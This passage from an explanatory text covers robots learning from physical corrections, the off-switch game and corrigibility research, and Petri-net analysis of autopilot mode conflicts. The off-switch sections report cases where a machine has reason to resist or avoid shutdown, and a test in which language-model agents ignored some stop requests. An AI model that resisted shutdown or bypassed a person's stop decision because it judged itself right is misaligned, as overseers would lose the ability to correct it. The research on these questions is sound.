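| New weights, one feature updated | −0.3 | 0 |

The weight of −0.3 makes the robot lose reward for carrying the cup high, as the person wanted, but the weight of +0.1 makes it gain reward for tilting the cup. The intended path now scores −0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.13. A path at the same height with a tilt of 0.6 scores −0.09, so the robot chooses it if the path is not longer. An accidental twist can therefore lead the planner to tilt the cup much further than the person did.

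*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it keeps the −0.3 for height and ignores the tilt. A person who wants to change both can push again.

The rule works only if the largest change is the intended one. If the push had lowered the path by 0.1 and tilted the cup by 0.2, the robot would have learned from the accidental tilt and ignored the intended lowering. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the arm in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

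### Ten people correct a wrong path

Losey and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. In the first study, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, used both ordinary impedance control and the learning method, with the order balanced across participants. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot.

In each of three tasks, the arm had the wrong objective and tilted the cup it was carrying, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. The researchers chose the correct objective, showed participants the path it produced, and asked them to achieve it with as little interaction as possible. Participants attempted each task twice with each method. Only one weight needed correcting in each task, so it made no difference whether a method updated all features or just one.

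Participants pushed the learning arm with less force and for less time, and its path was closer to the correct one (p < 0.0001 for all three results). They also rated the arm on a seven-point scale, where higher scores are better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood how the person wanted the task done | 1.70 | 5.10 | below 0.0001 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 | below 0.0001 |
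| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 | below 0.0001 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Response was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

The first rating is weak evidence for the method because one of its questions was whether the robot had learned from corrections, and the impedance arm could not learn. The reductions in force and time are more useful evidence. Each movement lasted only 15 seconds, so the arm must have learned quickly enough to help within a single movement.

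The learning arm was no more predictable than the other arm. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". The arm had no such mode, but the participant saw only that its behaviour had suddenly changed. A machine that revises its goal can end a conflict and still leave the operator misunderstanding how it works.

### Updating one feature or all of them

The second study compared the two update rules with twelve participants. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants did both tasks with both rules. The researchers told them which rule the arm was following and which features it used, but not how to teach it.

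| Result | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | Better with one at a time |
| Final error in tilt | Smaller with one at a time | Smaller with one at a time |
| Final error in height | Larger with one at a time | Smaller with one at a time |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

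Updating one feature at a time was clearly better when both features were wrong. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the tilt but left a larger error in the height, the only feature participants were trying to correct. This is possibly because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot discarded the correction the person intended.

The one-at-a-time rule improved what the arm learned, but the study found no significant difference in how hard or how long participants pushed. Participants thought that the arm using this rule interpreted their corrections better (p = 0.031) and that they had less to undo (p below 0.01), but they did not feel more successful at teaching it.

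### Was the push deliberate?

The method assumes that a push is deliberate and that the path the person intends is better than the planned one. Both assumptions were reasonable in these studies because the researchers had told participants to correct the arm and had shown them the right path. In a kitchen, someone may brush against the arm while reaching for a glass, and the method would treat that contact as a correction.

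If an accidental bump lowers the path by 0.3, the update rule changes the height weight by −0.3, just as it would for a deliberate push. An impedance-controlled arm springs back with no lasting effect, but a learning arm keeps the new weight until someone corrects it, so accidents can do more harm when the arm treats contact as information.

Asking the person to signal that a push is deliberate would remove much of this ambiguity. In *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots by hand, the operator holds down a button to pause the robot's policy (the learned rule that chooses its movements) and guide the arm. The robot records the guided movement for later training. When the intervention starts, the robot resets its reference position to the arm's current position. This reduces any sudden jump, although *PAKT* gives no formal guarantee about the worst-case force.

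This is traded control, so the policy and the operator don't pull against each other. The drawback is that the operator has to use the button first, and the Nagoya crew were slow to use theirs. An operator can push the arm without that step, which is a good reason for a robot to respond to pushes as well.

A deliberate push can also come from a mistake about the facts. Suppose someone pushes the arm up because they think it will hit a glass, when it would have cleared the glass safely. The person and the arm share the goal of keeping the glass intact, so by the test in the first section the conflict is only about a fact. The update rule would still record a preference for carrying the cup higher, because its likelihood includes what the person wants but does not allow for false beliefs about where the arm is going.

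### Corrections that belong together

The update rule also treats each push as independent of the others. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* how this can mislead a robot. Two arms carried a full grocery bag between them towards the wrong place on a table. Participants had to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but could push only one arm at a time.

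The first push moved one arm towards the right place and briefly distorted the bag. The second moved the other arm and restored the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own will infer that the person doesn't mind if the bag is squashed. The final path alone is also misleading, because the bag may still be in the wrong shape along parts of it.

Li, Canberk and colleagues therefore scored the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate objective, they added up the rewards of the paths after each push, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtracted the person's total effort. They compared this score with the best score possible under that objective with the same number of pushes. Finding the best sequence is slow, so they computed it in advance, which let the robot update its belief during the task.

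Nine participants each corrected the arms in five trials, and the robot had to pick the right objective out of three. It was correct in 82 per cent of cases when it used the sequence of pushes, 53 per cent when it used only the final path, and 31 per cent when it treated the pushes as independent. The last result was no better than guessing, which would have been right about 33 per cent of the time. The advantage of using the sequence depends on the task. In an online simulation with 15 participants and a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence because people could correct that robot almost completely.

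### When no known objective explains the push

A more basic difficulty is that the person may want something the robot has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but her push also brings the arm closer to the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay near the table. Keeping a full range of beliefs about the feature weights does not help, because none of those beliefs accounts for distance from people.

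Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way of changing the features that the robot knows. Someone who wants the cup lower should push mostly downwards. If they push mostly sideways, they are probably trying to achieve something else. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in its features, and compares it with the actual one:

confidence = k / (2 × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

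Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push. In a simplified case with two directions, someone pushes 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, and only the downward part affects a known feature. The actual push has a squared size of 10 and the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 1. The difference is 9, so the confidence is 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11. If the sideways part were only 0.2 units, the difference would be 0.04 and the confidence would be 25.

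To test the confidence estimate on real pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a JACO arm once in each run while it carried a cup, to change the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from the person. The arm did not learn during this experiment. Afterwards, the researchers recalculated the confidence as if the robot knew different sets of features. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and usually close to zero when it did not. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something false from them.

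The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability p that one of its known features explains a new push, and scales its learning accordingly:

new weights = old weights + rate × p × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

The robot learns as before when p is 1, but if p is 0 it learns nothing and treats the push as a disturbance again. It can therefore adjust how much it learns from each individual push.

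In a user study with 12 participants, this method made no significant difference when the robot knew the relevant feature. When the feature was unknown, the arm's path was significantly closer to the right one than with ordinary learning (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). But they did not feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. The method prevented the robot from learning the wrong thing but could not teach the robot about the missing feature.

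### An unexplained push as a conflict marker

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea by estimating confidence separately for each possible objective. If confidence is low for all of them, the robot can flag a conflict. The Delft torque measure shows only that two sides are pushing against each other, whereas low confidence suggests that the person's reason for pushing is missing from the robot's model.

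Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses to the flag. A robot carrying an object together with a person could stop and ask what they want. An assistive robot working close to someone could dismiss the push and continue with its task. Dismissing the push makes sense if the contact was accidental. But if the person wants something the robot can't represent, dismissing it leaves them in the same position as someone pushing an ordinary impedance-controlled arm.

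The robot can't tell from low confidence alone whether an unexplained push is an attempt to correct something else "or possibly nothing at all", as the 2018 work puts it. The robot should leave its weights alone in either case, so the distinction doesn't matter for learning, but it matters a lot for handling a conflict. A repeated or sustained push would be a reason to stop and ask, since people rarely bump into an arm several times in the same direction.

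The marker can also miss a conflict. In one experiment, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot did not know. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, a feature the robot did know, so it inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. When other participants took paths that did not avoid the laptop, the robot's confidence was correctly low.

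The method can also raise false alarms. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, the mathematically best path dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at a goal the robot knew, although the robot identified the goal correctly from all 12 demonstrations together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move.

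Giving the robot more features lets it represent more goals but also makes conflicts harder to detect. With enough features, some combination of weights will explain almost any single push. The robot then needs many varied corrections to detect that no one objective explains them all, and the person has to keep working against it in the meantime.

### Corrections in recent work

Recent research also uses signals other than the direction and force of the push. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses when someone intervenes as a clue to their goal, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes people make to the robot's surroundings. For example, a person could reveal a preference by moving a laptop out of the arm's way, without touching the arm.

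People may also correct different robots differently. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, on how a robot's skill and the readability of its movements affect the corrections it receives. If these factors do affect corrections, the same push can mean different things on different robots, and a likelihood fitted to one robot may be wrong for another.

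*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives human corrections a more limited role. The robot uses them to estimate which coordinated joint movements to adjust and by roughly how much. It then tries adjustments within that range and keeps those that earn more task reward, instead of copying the person's movements. This protects it from clumsy demonstrations, since a correction only has to indicate the right kind of adjustment.

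But the task reward still determines whether the robot has succeeded, as a trained classifier does in *PAKT*. Corrections in these systems help a robot reach its existing goal more reliably, whereas in Bajcsy and Losey's method they change the goal itself. Only a change of goal can resolve an intent conflict when the person wants a different result from the one the robot's reward measures.

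## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to accept being stopped

The robot arm in the previous section treated a push as evidence about what the person wanted. An off switch is a harder case because a machine that is off can't pursue any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed goal therefore has a reason to keep its switch from working, even if nobody designed it to protect itself.

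In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. This question is part of *corrigibility*. Under the 2015 definition quoted in *Human Control* (2023), a corrigible machine at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.

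### Three moves

The game has two players, a person and a machine, and one action that the machine could take. The machine moves first and has three options. It can take the action without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the machine can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The machine's objective is the person's benefit, so both players receive the same payoff. Three other assumptions are that asking carries no penalty, that the two play only once, and that the person's decision is the machine's only source of further information.

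Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, the machine never does worse by waiting for the person's decision. If the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than acting at once or switching itself off, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

### Working the numbers

Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its expected payoffs are

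acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for a faultless judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A judge who errs one time in ten stops a tenth of the good actions and allows a tenth of the bad ones:

waiting for this judge: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

Waiting is still clearly the best move. It would remain so until the judge was wrong about 43 per cent of the time.

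A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 9 from waiting for the same person's decision. By its estimate, the person can only reduce the expected value, so it has reason to prevent the stop. It is like a controller that cancels a disturbance, because the person's input can't change its target.

The table shows what happens between these two cases. Switching off is always worth 0.

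| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, faultless judge | Waiting, judge wrong 1 time in 10 | Best move with the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 | 1 | −0.9 | Switch itself off |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Act |

With the second judge, the machine stops waiting once it is about 95 per cent sure. If the judge is faultless, a completely certain machine has no reason to bypass the judge, but it also gains nothing by waiting.

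### When the press carries no information

If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting in the first example is worth −1, halfway between acting and switching off. A random decision can never make waiting better than both acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to lightning striking the machine. The machine has a reason to wait only if the person is more likely to stop bad actions than good ones.

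If the machine's belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

advantage = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × probability of a correction

Sensitivity is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises slightly. A correction is any decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if corrections were random, and it is the only term left when sensitivity is zero.

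People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−worth / β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. Someone who wrongly stops the +10 action one time in ten would, under this formula, allow the −20 action only about one time in 82. Waiting in the first example would then be worth 5.3 instead of 4.6.

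The formula suits an attentive adult, but some people are much worse judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the machine more uncertain. A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more readily but is less useful to the person, and this loss grows when the machine has more possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

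### A "no" that the machine can ignore

Even a small chance that the human will answer wrongly can be enough to stop the machine from waiting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows this with Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If her answer is always correct, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, where 45 is the average value of the bookings she would want, so asking is better by only 0.5.

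The advantage of asking is small and disappears once her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. At the same level of confidence, the machine in the table would still benefit from asking at error rates up to 18 per cent, because a bad action there loses 20, while an unwanted booking loses only 5 on average. The machine's incentive to wait therefore depends on the stakes as well as on its confidence.

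Alice may give a wrong answer by mistake, but Neth points out that the assistant may also mishear her, or she may lie about what she wants, even to herself.

Deferring to a person's answer is also different from learning from it. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the assistant hears "no". By Bayes' rule, there is still a 16 per cent chance that she wants the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she does and lose 5 if she doesn't, so booking has an expected value of about 2.8. An assistant that was free to choose after hearing her answer would book anyway. When people can make mistakes, the original result holds only if the machine has reason to let their decision bind it.

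One reply is that a machine with good evidence that someone is mistaken should sometimes overrule them, as the toddler example suggests. Neth accepts this if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify a person's preferences correctly in advance. With this condition, they have to get the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences right instead.

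Neth also doubts that real machines will meet the theorem's other conditions, such as always maximising expected value and updating beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. A machine whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome can do better by that rule if it avoids information. Nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the game's decision rule.

### An error in the machine's own objective

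*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where the fault lies in the machine. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the game, a machine serves a person whose goals it has to infer. Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and tells the machine what to do.

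In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the −50 outcome count as +54. That machine prefers the risky action in either case, so the person's instructions make no difference. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 per game on average. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever they do. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to follow it.

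This is a true intent conflict by the test in the first section. The machine would still oppose the person if both had the same correct information about the risky action, because the loss is a gain under its objective.

The result improves if programmers hard-code the machine to obey a stop. The person can then order the safe action and stop the machine if it disobeys. This yields 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But it works only if the machine can't avoid the situation where the stop applies.

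Carey also considered rewarding the machine for accepting a stop. A large reward makes even a well-functioning machine shut down when it should be working. If the reward exactly offsets what the machine loses by stopping, a trivial advantage or disadvantage can determine whether it avoids the stop.

Defenders of the game can answer that its theorem still holds when the machine's model is correct. Carey makes the stronger argument that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, so the button should not depend on the machine having a correct prior and reward model. The 737 MAX's cutout switches met part of this requirement, since they stopped the stabilizer's motor regardless of what MCAS had calculated. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the machine has no incentive to remove, but leaves its design open.

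### Learning until the person has nothing to add

Even a machine with no programming errors may not stay uncertain about its objective. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that is unsure which of several objectives is right but believes that people know. If it sees its programmers reaching for the switch, it concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong objective, which gives it a reason to let them stop it. But it may do better still by avoiding the stop, learning what people want from observing them, and then pursuing that objective itself.

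In the first example, if the machine could find out for certain whether the action was worth +10 or −20, acting on that knowledge would be worth 6, compared with 4.6 for waiting for the judge who errs one time in ten. A machine that expects to learn the answer later therefore has a reason to avoid being stopped now, while it is still uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that another source of information could also remove the machine's reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such a source as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and sufficiently informative human decisions.

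*Problem of fully updated deference* argues that making the machine believe it can't learn any more from people removes its reason to defer. The machine defers because it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right objective, and if that is true, it can learn from watching them. Uncertainty that it can never resolve has no further effect, because the machine averages over the remaining possibilities and pursues the result as a fixed goal.

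How dangerous this is depends on what the machine finally concludes. If it reliably learned what people want, they would have little need to stop it, and the article accepts that this would solve the larger problem. The machine is dangerous if it learns all it can and still ends up with the wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an explainer of the dispute for general readers, jokes about an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might accept correction about the colour, but it would have no similar reason to let people stop it from making paperclips.

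The argument also depends on how well the machine can learn without the person's decision. If its own investigation were wrong more often than the judge, waiting would still be better in the example. So designers have some protection while the machine is a poor observer, but less as it improves.

### When the machine has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files with a machine's help. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each case.

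| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person has to decide from the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Under the best plan, the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks permission only for modern code. The person then knows that a request means the code is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4. Both players want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational, yet the machine does better by sometimes denying them the chance to stop it. When it runs legacy code on version 2.0, it does something a fully informed person would have stopped.

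Garber and colleagues show that the machine loses nothing by always waiting if the person observes everything the machine observes, and that it never needs to wait if it observes everything the person observes. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the best plan is for the machine to run one of the two types of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person makes fewer decisions.

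Communication has a similar effect. If the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, there is again a best plan in which it always waits. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one message to the set can change the machine from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Garber and colleagues argue that these plans can be undesirable even though they maximise the shared payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about. They assume free feedback, a single round and shared payoffs, and leave open how often cases like these arise in practice.

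*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their game and specifies a small set of utilities that guarantees corrigibility in it. The off switch counts as functional only if the machine shuts down when it waits and the person then signals "off". With these utilities, safety depends less on the machine's uncertainty, but programmers would still have to implement them without an error like the one in Carey's example.

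### What the game leaves out

In the game, waiting carries no penalty and switching off always has a payoff of 0. But a real car or aircraft keeps moving while the person decides, and switching off its automation can be dangerous, as the Moscow crew found. With the table's second judge, a machine that is 90 per cent sure gains only 0.9 by waiting, so it would do better to act at once if the delay reduced the payoff by more than that.

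The game also doesn't model how the machine recognises that someone wants it to stop. A press of the switch is unmistakable, unlike the first officer's push on the control column at Nagoya. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a "shutdown request", which people can make in other ways. This is more realistic, but the machine still has to recognise the request before it can respond.

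*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is one of several tests of language-model agents from 2025 and 2026. It found that seven models failed to comply with 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of stop requests in three settings, although they could check who had sent the requests. In some of these cases, the model questioned whether the request was genuine or interpreted it as a deadline.

Finally, the game assumes that the machine can tell the person what it intends. When the machine waits, it announces the action, and the person then knows exactly what the action would be worth. A real operator may misunderstand the announcement or, like the Lion Air pilots with MCAS, receive none. Poor explanations also weaken the machine's reason to wait, because they make the person a worse judge. In the first example, the machine would gain nothing by asking if its description were so unclear that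 the person chose wrongly 43 per cent of the time.

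## Finding conflicts in an autopilot's logic before anyone flies it

An autopilot can change mode without the pilot finding out, whereas in the off-switch game the person learns from the machine what it is about to do. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) searched an autopilot's logic for such changes and predicted three conflicts. They then had ten pilots fly through all three in a simulator.

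An operator can miss a mode change in two ways. A *hidden transition* is a mode change that the automation makes without signaling the operator. A transition is *unseen* if there was a signal but the operator missed it, perhaps because the display was poor or the operator was busy.

### One token for the autopilot and one for the pilot

A Petri net is a type of diagram from Carl Adam Petri's 1962 doctoral thesis. Its *places* stand for conditions, and its *transitions* stand for events. A *token* in a place means that the condition currently holds. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A transition can fire only when every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition's outgoing arrows lead to.

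A deposit box with two locks is a small example. One place stands for "the customer's key is in", another for "the clerk's key is in", and arrows from both lead to the transition "the box opens". The transition can't fire if either place is empty.

Pizziol and colleagues use one token to mark the autopilot's actual mode and another to mark the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in, given the pilot's own inputs and the signals they noticed. The model assumes that the pilot knows how the autopilot works and understands every signal they notice.

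Suppose the aircraft is flying level and both tokens are in "level". A joint transition moves both tokens to "climb" when the pilot selects a climb, or when the autopilot starts one and the pilot notices. A hidden transition moves only the autopilot's token to "climb".

| Situation | Autopilot's token | Pilot's token | Joint transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | level | level | can fire |
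| After the pilot selects a climb | climb | climb | has fired |
| After a hidden change instead | climb | level | cannot fire |

In the last row, the joint transition needs a token in the autopilot's "level" place, but that place is empty. The transition is *dead*, meaning that nothing in this small net can enable it again. The pilot can still press buttons, but chooses them as if the aircraft were in level flight while the autopilot is climbing. A dead transition therefore marks a possible conflict.

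Software could also look directly for the mismatch between the tokens. Pizziol and colleagues rejected this because someone would first have to list every contradictory pair of places, whereas software can find dead transitions without knowing what the places mean.

They call the result a deadlock, but the term usually has a stricter meaning. In *Using Petri Nets for Context-Adaptive Robot Explanations* (2025), a net is in deadlock when no transition can fire. In their deadlock, the autopilot may keep changing modes while one joint transition can never fire. This is closer to the local deadlock in *Simplification of Robotic System Model Analysis by Petri Net Meta-Model Property Transfer* (2024), where two subsystems are stuck and a third keeps running.

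A whole team missed a hidden transition in July 2011, when the French aerospace laboratory ONERA was testing an unmanned helicopter. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais recount in *What the heck is it doing?* that it began to rain while the helicopter was flying the first leg of its route. A safety pilot took over to land it and accidentally flew it over the waypoint that ended the leg. The software moved on to the second leg, but the ground team's part of the procedure followed such changes only in automatic flight.

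When the rain stopped, the safety pilot switched automatic flight back on and the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The team expected it to resume the first leg, so they thought it had failed and began to panic. In the net, the event that should have moved their token had already occurred, so the token stayed on the first leg.

### Three patterns to search for

Earlier research had described three kinds of badly designed interaction between crews and autopilots. Pizziol and colleagues turned each into a pattern of places and transitions to look for in a larger net. *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, 2005) describes real incidents that help illustrate these patterns.

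In the *automated behaviour* pattern, the autopilot changes mode by itself, as in the climb above. In one incident, an autopilot disconnected because the aircraft was flying too fast. The overspeed alarm took priority over the disconnection alarm, and the crew dealt with the speed while still believing the autopilot was flying.

In the second pattern, *operator authority limits*, the autopilot undoes a pilot's action. The pilot selects a mode, which moves both tokens, and a hidden transition then moves the autopilot's token back. One of the incidents comes close to this pattern. The crew had selected the descent to the runway, but the aircraft went too fast for its configuration. The autopilot stopped the descent and climbed towards the height set for a go-around, although the crew still wanted to land.

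In the *side effect* pattern, one action by the pilot changes two things, and the pilot learns of only one. During an approach, a pilot entered a new waypoint at 1,200 feet above the ground. This also took the autopilot out of its approach mode and made it descend at a steady 1,000 feet per minute. The crew did not notice immediately, and the aircraft levelled off at about 400 feet.

### Predicting three conflicts

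Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot for the study, borrowing its logic from several modern ones. When the aircraft was level or descending and came within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot climbed at 1,000 feet per minute to slow it down. If the aircraft exceeded its speed limits, the autopilot disconnected, and the speed alarm silenced the disconnection alarm. If the selected rate of climb or descent led away from the selected height, the autopilot levelled off.

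The analysis found three transitions that were certain to leave another transition dead:

- a climb that interrupts level flight near the maximum speed
- a disconnection when the aircraft exceeds that speed
- a level-off that interrupts a descent near the maximum speed, because climbing would contradict the lower target height.

All three matched the automated behaviour pattern, so the experiment did not test the other two patterns. None of the changes was completely hidden. In the interrupted level flight, for example, the display showed the new vertical speed in red, but Pizziol and colleagues assumed that pilots would miss it because the display was poor. The prediction therefore depends partly on a judgement about the display that the analyst must make before the net is useful.

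### Ten pilots who knew what was coming

The ten participants were staff at a French aerospace institute who flew light aircraft. Their flying experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours, and their experience with automated cockpits from 10 to 1,000 hours. The researchers told them to expect abnormal situations, illustrated each one with a real incident, and taught them the autopilot's logic. Participants had to recall the logic at least twice before an hour of simulator training, in which they met the three problems, explained them and recovered from them. The 15-minute test followed immediately.

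Soon after take-off, air traffic control told the pilots to level off at once because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The aircraft's speed was just below the limit, so the autopilot began to climb. Later, a jet stream pushed the aircraft over its speed limit 300 feet below its target height, and the autopilot disconnected while the aircraft was still climbing. Finally, controllers asked the pilots to speed up during a descent, and the autopilot levelled off.

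The researchers counted a conflict as detected if the pilot said something like "What is going on here?" or took a relevant action. They counted it as solved if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of where it should have been. The table gives the number of pilots in each case.

| Conflict | Met it | Detected it | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level flight | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection near the target height | 10 | 10 | 7 |
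| Level-off instead of descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the unwanted climb by slowing down in time. Another never flew fast enough to trigger the interrupted descent.

The study's abstract and detailed results give different detection counts for two of the conflicts. The abstract reports that eight participants did not notice the climb, but the detailed results show seven. This is probably because all eight pilots who failed to solve this conflict said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the missed height, although the researchers had recorded one of them as detecting the conflict during the flight. The abstract also reports that every participant detected the interrupted descent, but the detailed results show that only eight of the nine who encountered it did.

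Pilots who noticed a conflict did not always understand it. Only one pilot could explain the interrupted descent. The others thought the autopilot had failed, although they had practised this situation within the past hour or so. When the autopilot disconnected, half the pilots took 18 seconds or longer to begin a relevant action, even though they only had to press the autopilot button.

### How much the experiment supports the method

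Pizziol and colleagues would have counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to solve a conflict that the net predicted, which is an easy test to pass. A stricter test would also have included mode changes for which the net predicted no conflict, to see whether pilots coped better with those. Without that comparison, the results show that these three situations are difficult, but not that the net can distinguish them from easy ones.

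The pilots' success rate differed significantly across the three conflicts (Cochran's Q = 6.4, p < 0.05). Recalculating from the detailed results gives the same value for the eight pilots who met all three. But the conflicts came in a fixed order and at different workloads. The unwanted climb came first, when the pilots were busy entering instructions from controllers. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they had little else to do and were watching the altimeter because they were close to their target height.

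The margins for error also differed. With traffic 600 feet above and a required separation of 500 feet, a pilot could climb only 100 feet too high, which takes six seconds at the autopilot's full rate of climb. After the disconnection, a pilot had 300 feet to the target and another 500 feet beyond it, or about 32 seconds at the assigned rate. This difference can't explain why seven pilots never noticed the climb, but it makes the solution rates hard to compare.

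Ten light-aircraft pilots are too few to estimate how often an airline crew would fail. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that airline pilots have more experience with automation. They consider the disconnection critical even though seven of the ten pilots solved it, because aviation rules require catastrophic events to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

The claim that the method gives no false positives is weaker than it sounds. It means only that every situation the method reports *may* remain unsolved, which almost no result could contradict. Their net treats the disconnection and the climb the same way, although most pilots handled the disconnection and almost none handled the climb. The method would also flag a hidden change to the mode that the pilot was about to select. A designer who wants to know which warnings deserve attention would reasonably call that a false alarm.

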